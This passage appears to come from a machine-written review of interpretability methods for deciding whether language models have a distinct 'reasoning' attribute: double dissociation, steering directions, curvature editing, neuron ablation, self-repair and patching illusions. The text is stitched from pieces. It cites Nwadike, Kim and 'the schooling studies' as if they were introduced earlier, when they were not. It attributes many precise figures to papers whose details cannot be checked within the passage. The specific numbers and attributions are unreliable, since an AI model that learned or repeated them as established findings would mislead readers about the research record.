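A second patient with the opposite problem rules this out. Suppose both tasks depend on a single resource r, and the scores A(r) for puzzles and B(r) for history both rise with r. If the first patient does worse than the second on puzzles, then r₁ < r₂. If the first patient does better on history, then r₁ > r₂. These can't both be true, so the tasks can't depend on one resource alone. The argument works however difficult the tasks are.

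A double dissociation requires comparing the two patients on the same task. If one patient scores 30 on puzzles and 20 on history, and another scores 60 and 80, each is weaker at a different task. But the second patient is better at both, so a single resource could explain the scores.

Even a true double dissociation doesn't show that the brain has a separate module for each task. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, showed this with a small neural network that learned to get from a word's spelling to its meaning. Feed-forward connections carried activity from spelling towards meaning, and recurrent connections fed activity back so that the network could improve on its first attempt. As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, the concrete words had more features of meaning than the abstract ones, so the recurrent connections helped more with them. Damage to the feed-forward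 connections mainly impaired abstract words and damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired concrete words, even though the network had no module for either kind of word.

The double dissociation revealed a real difference between the two sets of connections, but someone who saw only the test scores would have described it wrongly. Two ablations in a language model might likewise have opposite effects on "reasoning" and "knowledge" tasks because one set of components handles long prompts and the other handles rare names.

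Chance can also produce opposite deficits. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes apparent double dissociations in a network with only one route and one mechanism, and explains them as the tails of a bell curve. Suppose random lesions hurt two tasks equally on average, but the difference between the losses has a standard deviation of five points. Among 1,000 lesions, about 23 will hurt the first task by at least ten points more than the second, and about 23 will do the opposite. A researcher who reported only one of each would seem to have found two systems. This is a particular risk with AI models, because researchers can easily make thousands of lesions.

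Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation, as a general principle, can't reliably uncover cognitive structure, and that each case needs to be judged alongside other evidence. For an AI model, that evidence would include how researchers chose the components to ablate and what else the ablation changed.

### A direction between recall and reasoning

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looks for one direction in activation space that governs whether a model reasons or remembers. It studies four base models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. The steering vector for each model is the difference in average activations between questions that need reasoning, such as "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?", and questions that need memory, such as one about the capital of the USA.

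The reasoning questions came from GSM8K, its multilingual version MGSM, and part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The memory questions came from the rest of MMLU-Pro, the factual questions in PopQA, and the humanities part of a Chinese exam benchmark. Hong and colleagues steered the models towards reasoning on the first group and towards memory on the second. Scores rose in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 3.9 points in each group. The gains were larger on both parts of MMLU-Pro (nearly 8 points on average) than on GSM8K (1.9) or PopQA (1.3).

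These gains don't amount to a dissociation, because the direction of steering changed with the task. A further experiment comes closer to one. As α increased from zero, scores on GSM8K rose in all four models, and as α decreased, scores on the memory part of MMLU-Pro improved steadily. Neither general damage nor a difference in difficulty can explain these opposite effects.

But a single control that shifts a model between reasoning and memory doesn't show that the two are separable parts. It might only change how the model responds, for example whether it works through a problem or gives the first answer that comes up. In one case, Hong and colleagues asked Llama how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher. Llama worked its way to a quarter of the original speed, which is wrong. When they steered it towards memory, it correctly answered that frequency makes no difference.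 Llama evidently had the relevant knowledge even when it answered wrongly.

The larger problem is how the study defined reasoning. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate every MMLU-Pro question from 0 to 1, and counted those above 0.5 as reasoning. GPT-4o was told to add 0.5 if a question contained numbers or percentages and 0.3 for each step of calculation, so a question with some numbers and one calculation would normally score 0.8. One example in the instructions was a legal problem, described there as requiring several steps of reasoning, but it scored 0.35, which put it on the memory side. The direction may therefore represent calculation, or just the presence of numbers.

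Hong and colleagues argue that the direction does not just track superficial features of the questions, because it separates reasoning questions from knowledge questions across subjects, formats and languages. This makes it unlikely that the direction tracks particular English words, but it could still track numbers, which are more common in physics problems than in history questions in any language. The researchers also found that a question's position along the direction correlated with GPT-4o's rating at .84 in Llama and .75 in Mistral. But they had used the same ratings to sort the MMLU-Pro questions, so the correlations are weaker support than they seem. They do not report steering with a random vector of the same length for comparison.

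Hong and colleagues also tested the models on GSM-Symbolic, which takes 100 problems from GSM8K and makes 50 versions of each with different numbers and other details. Steering away from reasoning lowered scores on GSM-Symbolic more than on GSM8K, and a very small push (α = −0.05) even improved GSM8K scores slightly. They suspect that the models had seen GSM8K in training and were partly answering from memory. If so, GSM8K measures something different in these models than in a model that has never seen it. But this is a single dissociation, so scores on GSM-Symbolic could also have fallen more because it is harder.

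### Weights that hold memorised text

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, did not have to define reasoning in advance, because they chose what to remove by the curvature of the loss. Curvature is how sharply the model's errors increase as its weights move in a given direction. A memorised passage depends on precise weights, so its loss curves steeply in some direction. That direction is different for each passage, so these directions look almost flat when the loss is averaged over a large amount of text, while directions that help with many texts stay curved.

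To estimate this average, Merullo and colleagues divided each weight matrix into pieces and gave each piece a curvature of

Πᵢⱼ = λᵢμⱼ

Here μⱼ is how strongly the matrix's inputs vary in direction j, and λᵢ is how strongly the gradients (the sensitivity of the loss to the matrix's outputs) vary in direction i. The edit kept the most curved pieces, enough to make up 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest. It changed some of the MLP weights in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B. The percentages below are scores before and after the edit.

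| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training passages exactly | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| PopQA, facts from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| TriviaQA, facts from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| TriviaQA with a relevant article in the prompt | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Working out who is lying | 82.4 | 82.8 |

The two TriviaQA results are the best-matched comparison in these experiments. Before the edit, the model scored about the same on both versions. After the edit, its score fell 13.2 points when it had to recall the answer but only 4.0 when it could read it, so difficulty is a poor explanation for the gap. However, this comparison separates recall from reading and doesn't test whether recall is separate from reasoning.

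The evidence that reasoning survived is more mixed. On a task that involves tracking three shuffled objects, OLMo scored 34.8% before the edit and 37.2% after it, but guessing would give about 33%. On a test of formal fallacies with two possible answers, it went from 54% to 52%. Both scores were close to chance before the edit and had little room to fall, so these results don't show that the model kept an ability. The last two tasks in the table are much better evidence, because guessing would give only 50% on each.

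Merullo and colleagues showed only a single dissociation, because they didn't try to remove reasoning while keeping facts. They did compare their edit with BalancedSubnet, a method that trains a model to forget particular passages. The two methods damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text about equally, but they ranked in opposite order on two unrelated tasks. On TriviaQA, answered from memory, the model scored 64.8% after the curvature edit and 76.6% after BalancedSubnet. On a test of adjective order ("big red ball", not "red big ball"), it scored 72.8% after the curvature edit and 58.8% after BalancedSubnet. This is formally a double dissociation, but few people would conclude from it that OLMo has a module for adjective order. BalancedSubnet often made the model repeat the word "measure", so it may have disrupted the model's output in some other way.

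The loss of knowledge was also uneven. Accuracy on common types of facts, such as a country's largest city, changed very little, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% of its original level. A benchmark of famous facts and one of obscure facts could therefore lead to quite different conclusions about whether an edit had removed "knowledge".

### Language units and a random control

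Language is a useful comparison because neuroscientists have a standard method for locating it in the brain. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, the same materials used in brain scans of people. They selected the 1% of units whose activations rose most for real sentences, then ablated them in ten models with up to 13 billion parameters. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen units, three times for each model.

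The ten models' average score on three language benchmarks fell from 73.3% to 44.8% without the language units, but only to 70.9% without the random ones. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B mostly repeated the word "fool" without its language units, but correctly continued "jumps over the lazy dog" without the random units.

People with damage confined to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that their models show no such separation, because a model without its language units can't understand any task given in words. Their result therefore isn't even a single dissociation between language and reasoning.

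A random control also doesn't rule out damage caused by outlier neurons, which have unusually large activations. In Gemma 2B, ablating just 46 units lowered the average score from 69.7% to 45.4%. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that such results could come from outlier neurons rather than a language network. Setting an outlier neuron to zero can disrupt a model whatever the neuron does, and a random sample will seldom include many outliers unless researchers match it for activation strength.

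AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for reasoning units by contrasting hard sums with easy ones. Ablating these units in Qwen2.5-3B lowered its score on a mathematics benchmark from 48.8% to 39.8%, but ablating random units lowered it to 39.4%, so the drop was not evidence that the selected units were specific to reasoning. In Phi-3.5-Mini, ablating the selected units lowered the score from 40.3% to 32.1%, while ablating random units raised it slightly. They found the pattern they expected from reasoning units in only three of the ten models.

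The method wasn't more reliable in larger models. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) tested 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Ablating the units chosen for mathematics often harmed theory-of-mind performance more than ablating the units chosen for theory of mind did.

Han and colleagues report the clearest double dissociation. Ablating neurons for a formal reasoning task lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.0% and on tasks from other domains by 3.0%. Ablating neurons from the other domains lowered accuracy on formal tasks by only 1.9%. Before ablation, the six models averaged between 81% and 85% accuracy in every domain, so the domains were about equally difficult.

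These results also separate formal from physical reasoning, but knowledge may account for part of the difference. One physical task is to say whether an iron chain will sink in a swimming pool, and another is to say whether toffee dissolves in boiling water. A model could answer both from stored facts about iron and toffee, without reasoning. Han and colleagues could test this by adding questions about history or geography and checking whether they depend on the same neurons as the physical tasks.

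### Does arithmetic belong with reasoning or with recall?

In some of these studies, arithmetic counts as reasoning by definition, but in OLMo it fell together with recall:

| Study | Parameters | Arithmetic goes with | Arithmetic separates from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 7–9 billion | Other questions rated as reasoning | Factual recall |
| Merullo and colleagues | 7 billion | Factual recall and recitation | Logic without numbers |
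| Han and colleagues | 24–123 billion | Logic and computer code | Language, physical and social tasks |

In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. After the curvature edit, OLMo could still plan the solution. It wrote out exactly the same steps as before and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

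Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found could be such machinery. Under either explanation, the edit would harm arithmetic, because curvature reflects how widely a model uses some weights, not whether it uses them to remember or to calculate. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could check whether the edited model loses rare sums more often than common ones, and whether its wrong answers are only slightly off.

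The edit also lowered scores on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro from 23.4% to 15.8%, while scores on the computer science questions stayed at about 26%. Both sets have the same format, and OLMo's scores on them were similar before the edit. This makes it more likely that the edit damaged calculation in particular.

Hong's direction and Merullo's edit may therefore affect different stages of solving a problem. The direction could influence whether a model starts to solve a problem in steps, while the edit damages the calculation within a step. If so, steering the edited OLMo towards reasoning should improve its plans but not correct most of its arithmetic errors. Neither group ran this experiment.

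### Reasoning models and larger systems

The models in these experiments are far less capable than the leading systems of late 2026. Before steering, the best of Hong's four models solved 62% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, which are now easy for leading systems. We can't compare parameter counts because companies generally don't publish them for their best models.

The leading systems also reason differently, because developers train them to write long sequences of steps before they answer. Hong and colleagues limited each answer to 200 tokens and left open whether their direction would help with longer reasoning. Under Nwadike's definition, reasoning of any length happens in the written steps, so an intervention that improves short answers may not affect reasoning.

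Training could also change the direction itself. DiRL, a training method from 2026, uses Hong's direction to guide a model's exploration during reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned the model a reward. It calculates the direction once, at the start, and keeps it fixed. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that a single direction can separate reasoning questions from factual ones, but asks whether training changes that direction. If it does, steering along the old direction could leave the trained model's reasoning unaffected, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model's benchmark scores no longer depend on reasoning.

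### One attribute, several or none?

If reasoning were a single latent variable, an intervention that changed only that variable would move test scores in line with their loadings, as in the schooling studies. GSM8K and the true-or-false expressions should both have positive loadings, so their scores should move in the same direction. Merullo's edit lowered GSM8K scores by 22.8 points and raised true-or-false scores by 4.8, so it must have done more than weaken a single attribute that affects both. A general reasoning attribute could still exist if the edit damaged only calculation. But then differences in calculation also cause differences in GSM8K scores, so a low score doesn't show that a model reasons badly.

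Han's results also favour several attributes over one, since formal and physical reasoning depend on mostly different neurons. They give some evidence against there being no attributes at all, because if each task relied on its own collection of tricks, ablating the neurons for one formal task would have harmed other formal tasks less. However, the average for formal reasoning combines arithmetic, logic and code, so it doesn't show how closely arithmetic and logic are connected.

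Most plausibly, "reasoning" covers several attributes in these models, perhaps including calculation and the application of rules given in the prompt. This is still a guess, because Plaut's network would also have looked like two modules. A more direct test would use obscure facts and logic puzzles about invented objects, matched so that the intact model gets about 75% of each right. Researchers would look for one ablation that lowers accuracy only on the facts and another that lowers it only on the puzzles, then try both on new questions in different formats. If both effects remained selective, running GSM8K on the two altered models would show how much its scores depend on what each ablation impaired.

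## What does ablation show when a network compensates for damage?

When Han and colleagues ablated neurons for language tasks, scores on reasoning tasks hardly fell. This could mean either that the models don't use those neurons to reason or that the remaining components changed in a way that offset part of the ablation's effect, which researchers call self-repair.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

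Self-repair first turned up in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". They measured how far the logit for the right name, Mary, exceeded the logit for John. Three "name mover" heads seemed mainly responsible for the final step, copying the right name to the output. Yet when Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, now supplied the name. Four of these had behaved much like name movers even before the ablation, but one had mainly copied the wrong name.

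McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one attention layer at a time. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. For ablations in the middle layers, changes elsewhere in the network offset about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

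Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models while the models processed ordinary text. Self-repair was common in the later layers but very irregular. After the same ablation, the network might recover most of the loss on one word and hardly any on the next. On a third, the correct word's logit might end up higher than before the ablation. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

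### Direct and total effects

To measure self-repair, researchers compare two effects of an ablation. The total effect is the whole change in the output, including any change that comes about through later components. The direct effect is the change that would occur if every other component kept producing exactly what it produced in the intact model. If Y is the logit of the right answer, then

Total effect = Y(do(C = c′)) − Y(intact)

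Direct effect = Y(do(C = c′, M = m)) − Y(intact)

Here c′ is the value that replaces the activation of component C, M stands for all the other components, and m stands for their values in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect.

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer. When researchers ablate it, other heads add 1.4 more than they did before, so the logit falls by only 0.6. The direct effect is −2.0 and the total effect is −0.6, which gives

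Self-repair = −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4

If the other logits stay the same, a loss of 2.0 divides the odds of the right answer against any particular wrong one by 7.4, while a loss of 0.6 divides them by only 1.8. The smaller loss may not change a benchmark score. If the right answer's logit was 1.0 above the runner-up's, the model still gets the question right after losing 0.6, but without self-repair it would have lost 2.0 and got the question wrong.

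### A substitute or a released brake?

The same 1.4 can come about in two quite different ways:

| | Head adds | Later components add | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute, before ablation | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Substitute, after ablation | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Brake, before ablation | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| Brake, after ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, later components do some of the missing head's work. In the second, later components cancel 70% of what the head writes in the intact model, and they have nothing to cancel once it is removed. The direct effect is −2.0 and the total effect is −0.6 in both cases, so these two numbers can't distinguish them. In the first case, the head was supplying 2.0 in the intact model, so the total effect understates its contribution. In the second, its net contribution was only 0.6, so the direct effect overstates its importance.

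Some components of real models partly erase what earlier heads have written, and erase less when those heads are ablated. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that do this in the last MLP layer. On over 40% of the words where one head in Llama-7B had its strongest direct effect, a single neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of that effect after the head was ablated. GPT-2 small also has heads that lower the logit of whichever name the name movers have copied. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the Mary and John task to two such heads, and finds that the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

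Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a single rule covers most of these cases. They asked four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether short factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of its preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues gradually changed these neurons' activations from their normal values to the values they had on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. At each step they measured how much later components contributed to the verdict. If a component switched on only in an emergency, its contribution should have stayed level until the loss reached some threshold. Instead, it followed a nearly straight line:

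E(λ) = own + γλ

The dose λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the main neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they point to the wrong verdict. The slope γ is negative if the component opposes the main neurons. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the components' contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair happens when damage releases a counterweight already present in the intact model.

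The straight line is good evidence against an emergency switch, but it doesn't show that every counterweight is a brake. Both cases in the table fit the equation with γ = −1.4, where "own" is 0 for the brake and 1.4 for the substitute. A head with a negative slope could therefore still take on work that another head used to do.

This seems to be what happens in GPT-2 small. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablation of the three name movers with somewhat different prompts and methods, and the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29. As a group, the eight backup heads already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, and they contributed 1.68 after it. Their contribution grew roughly linearly as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers. For this task, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed their equation,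 all with negative slopes. Their main experiments cover only one task, with a one-word answer, so it's too early to say that the rule holds for reasoning.

Some self-repair involves no other component doing anything different. Before a model converts its last vector into logits, it divides the vector by a measure of its size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the vector a little smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the vector counts for more. Rushing and Nanda give the resulting change in the logit as

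Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation and ΔDE is the direct effect. Suppose the original logit is 15, the direct effect is −0.5, and S is 2% larger than S′. The first term is then +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Normalisation has made up for more than half of the loss, although no head or neuron has replaced the missing one.

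Estimates of how much normalisation contributes to the compensation vary widely. Rushing and Nanda estimate its contribution at around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat the figure as a rough guide. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalisation. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation divisors constant, the backup heads' importance still grew about 80% as much.

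### Why would a model have self-repair at all?

Nobody ablates a model's heads during ordinary use, so the ability to compensate for ablation seems like a waste of parameters. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them, may encourage this self-repair in some models, but it isn't necessary. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout was the cause, and OpenAI did use it to train GPT-2. But McGrath and colleagues also found self-repair in Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained without dropout.

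Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that many layers do similar work, each refining a draft of the answer in the vector it receives. On this account, if an early head has already copied "Mary", later heads add little, and if it hasn't, one of them copies the name instead. As evidence, Rushing and Nanda fed the backup heads the vectors that the name movers normally receive, and the backup heads began to copy names too. They also point out that some heads don't seem to have such backups, so the idea probably applies to some tasks more than others.

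*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern, found without ablation. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The pattern developed during pretraining, and a layer's correction grew or shrank with the previous layer's output. Removing a layer from such a model would also remove the reason for the next layer's correction, and the resulting change could look like self-repair. But the two families without the pattern were GPT-2 and Phi, which both use dropout. GPT-2 has the best-documented backup heads, so these corrections can't explain them.

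### Recovery through further training

Self-repair happens while the model processes a single prompt, without changing its weights. A damaged model can also recover through retraining. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied this in small models they had trained to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They removed the half of the neurons that responded most selectively to place names, then retrained the models on the original task.

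Ablation lowered DistilBERT's score from 0.937 to 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. After retraining for two passes through the training data, the score recovered to 0.915. The neurons most selective for place names had been concentrated in the last layer, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. Many of these neurons had responded to related words before retraining. One that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" came to respond also to "Damascus" and "Maltese".

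Lo and colleagues describe this as relearning, but the speed of the recovery doesn't show that anything about place names had survived. The original fine-tuning took only three passes through the same data, so the damaged model may have learned the task again from what remained of its general knowledge of language. The results from another model, DistilGPT2, also raise doubts about the choice of neurons. Removing the supposed place-name neurons lowered its score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219, so the chosen neurons mattered less than average for the task.

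If a score recovers while the weights stay the same, the intact model already contained whatever produced the recovery. If it recovers after retraining, that shows only that the damaged model could learn the task. The damage might have erased the ability to add, for example, and retraining might have taught it again. Attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge raise the same question of whether a recovered ability survived or was relearned.

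### Causes that have a backup

Philosophers discussed backup causes long before anyone found them in a neural network. In an example from Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw plainly caused the bottle to break, but it doesn't count as a cause under the simple counterfactual view, which defines a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened.

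Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as cases of this kind, which philosophers call preemption. In overdetermination, a related case, both rocks hit at the same moment and either would have been enough. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, where several components usually each add a little to the result. Researchers who remove one component at a time may miss causes under either preemption or overdetermination. If the backup were perfect, removing either component alone would change nothing, so they would miss both. In practice, they can usually find the first component because the backup compensates only partly.

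We can recover the right verdict about Suzy by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle. If we then take away Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was a cause. The direct effect applies the same idea to a network. We keep the backup heads at the values they had in the intact model and measure what removing the name movers does.

Brakes are more like another of Hall's examples, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. A head with a brake likewise sets off the response that cancels its effect. If the cancellation were complete, removing the head would have no total effect, even though the head influences the brake and the brake influences the answer.

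### Testing a benchmark when parts can compensate

An ablation can test the causal account only if it changes the attribute being measured, and when a network compensates fully, that attribute may not have changed. A blood test for kidney function may change little after someone donates a kidney, but this isn't evidence that the test is invalid or that the donated kidney wasn't working. If researchers ablate twenty heads in Llama and its score on a reasoning benchmark stays at 81%, they need to find out whether its reasoning got worse before they draw conclusions about the benchmark or the heads.

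A drop in score after ablation also doesn't show that the ablated part stored the ability. In Chinchilla, ablating the early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects. Later layers depend on the output of early ones whatever the task, just as a computer needs its power supply to do arithmetic. To show that a part is specific to reasoning, researchers still need the comparisons with other tasks and with other ablations of the same size.

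Self-repair can distort those comparisons too. Suppose a set of heads contributes equally to logic puzzles and factual questions, but the model has good backups only for the facts. Ablating the heads would lower the logic score and leave the factual score nearly unchanged, which would look like evidence that the heads are specialized for logic. Self-repair could also explain why Kim and colleagues' quantitative ablation had only a small effect on GSM8K, though mathematics may instead depend little on those weights.

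The most direct remedy is to ablate the suspected backups as well. If two sets of components can stand in for each other, removing both should do more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as that sum. Finding the backups is difficult because there are too many combinations to try them all. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and about 487,000 sets of three, and larger models have far more.

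Gong and colleagues shorten the search by ablating a known set S first, then scoring every other component u by how much more it matters as a result:

Growth(u) = effect of removing u when S is gone − effect of removing u when S is present

A component scores zero if it never matters or always matters equally, while a backup scores high. For the Mary and John task, a randomly chosen backup head outscored a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%, where chance is 50%. When Gong and colleagues instead began by removing other sets of three heads whose removal did about the same damage, the figure dropped to 40%, so the method was detecting backups for the name movers rather than a general response to damage.

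The evidence is weaker on other tasks. Growth agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.12. The search also has to start from a known set of components, and there is no undisputed set for reasoning.

Freezing later components shows how much of the score depends on their response to the ablation. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the eight backup heads at their original outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, so other components may have compensated for the frozen ones. Mueller also recommends activating a component when it would normally be inactive. A backup that does nothing noticeable in the intact model might still produce the behaviour when researchers switch it on.

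These methods also help with abilities that survive every small ablation. Such an ability may be real but spread over many components that can replace one another. But a researcher could explain away any negative result by saying that the ability is distributed, so that claim needs its own test. If reasoning is a distinct attribute with many backups, ablating some set of components together should lower scores on many kinds of reasoning problem while leaving scores on equally hard tasks of other kinds mostly intact. If reasoning scores fall only when the damage ruins performance on every kind of task, the experiments give no reason to think that the model has a separate attribute of reasoning rather than a general competence with text.

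Direct effects are less useful for studying how a model reasons than for studying how it copies a name. They measure only what a component contributes directly to the final answer, but a component that computes an intermediate step may affect the answer only through later components. Researchers could instead measure such a component's direct effect on the intermediate result, if they know where the model represents it.

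A model that writes out its reasoning may also recover by correcting its own errors. None of these studies measured this, because they all covered only a single next token. An ablation might cause an arithmetic error in the second line of a solution that the model corrects in the fifth. The final answer would be right, so the benchmark would record no loss. To detect this, researchers would have to check each step the ablated model wrote and count the errors it later corrected.

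## Can an intervention appear to find an attribute that is not there?

Self-repair can hide an attribute that a model has. Researchers can also make the opposite error, because an intervention can change a model's answers just as a theory predicts even if the model doesn't normally work that way. They might then call a benchmark valid for an attribute that doesn't affect its scores.

### A route that the model does not normally use

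In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda demonstrate the problem in a network with only three hidden numbers. The network turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and then computes

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

so the output always equals the input. The signal travels through h₃. The first number, h₁, also equals the input, but it has no effect on the output. The second, h₂, could affect the output but is always zero.

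Suppose researchers run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5. If they patch h₃, the output becomes 5, as it should. They get the same result if they leave h₃ alone and patch the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which is v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0):

h′ = h + [(h_source − h) · v]v = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The two runs differ in h₁, and the patch transfers part of that difference to h₂, which changes the output. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that the network uses h₁ and h₂ to pass on its input.

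Researchers can find such a direction by accident, because some methods search for any direction that changes the answer in the desired way. Distributed alignment search, for example, adjusts a direction step by step until patching it has the intended effect. Makelov and colleagues used it to search an MLP layer of GPT-2 small for a direction that represents which name comes first in the sentences about Mary and John. The layer had seemed unimportant for the task.

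Patching the direction they found there reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured by the logit difference, by 46.7%. Part of the direction could not affect anything later in the network, and without that part the reduction was only 13.5%. When they patched the whole layer, the preference rose by 8%. Patching a direction in the running total of the components' outputs reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model now favoured the wrong name on average. In the same two checks, this reduction was only slightly smaller, at 127.5% and 123.6%.

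The misleading direction also worked on new names, objects, places and templates when Makelov and colleagues tested it. They found an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the effect did not depend on anything the layer had learned.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the same check to h₃, the number that carries the signal in the small network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching with only the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the right direction too.

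That figure leaves out a step in Makelov's code, which first stretches the remaining part back to length 1. With that step, the output is 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 with stretching and 2.6 without it, so neither version of the check can identify the right direction in this network. The network has only one output, so any direction that affects it will pass once stretched. The layer in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so the check is more informative there, and the drop from 46.7% to 13.5% is still good evidence of an unusual route.

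Wu and colleagues also consider the effect in GPT-2 too weak to count as a discovery. The patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the running total. They point out that a logit difference can halve when the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, which changes no answers. But GPT-2 started with a much larger difference, giving the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. Reducing the logit difference by 46.7% would lower that ratio to about 6.5.

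Their objection to a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues looked for directions that would make a larger GPT-2 model place, for example, the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction may just insert one particular answer.

The two groups largely agree about what the patch does. Wu and colleagues think it shows how the network responds to changes, which may be enough for someone who wants to predict or control the network. The causal account requires more, because it concerns differences in scores that occur without patching. In the small network, h₂ is zero on every input, so it can't cause any difference between the unpatched outputs.

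### Many explanations of one network

Several explanations can fit the same network even without a dormant route. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The intermediate steps differ, so one would expect to be able to tell which method the network uses.

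Because the network was small, Méloux and colleagues could try every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, in which every neuron corresponds to a logic gate. The researchers then started from two algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

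Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and a set of neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond four did not clearly reduce it further.

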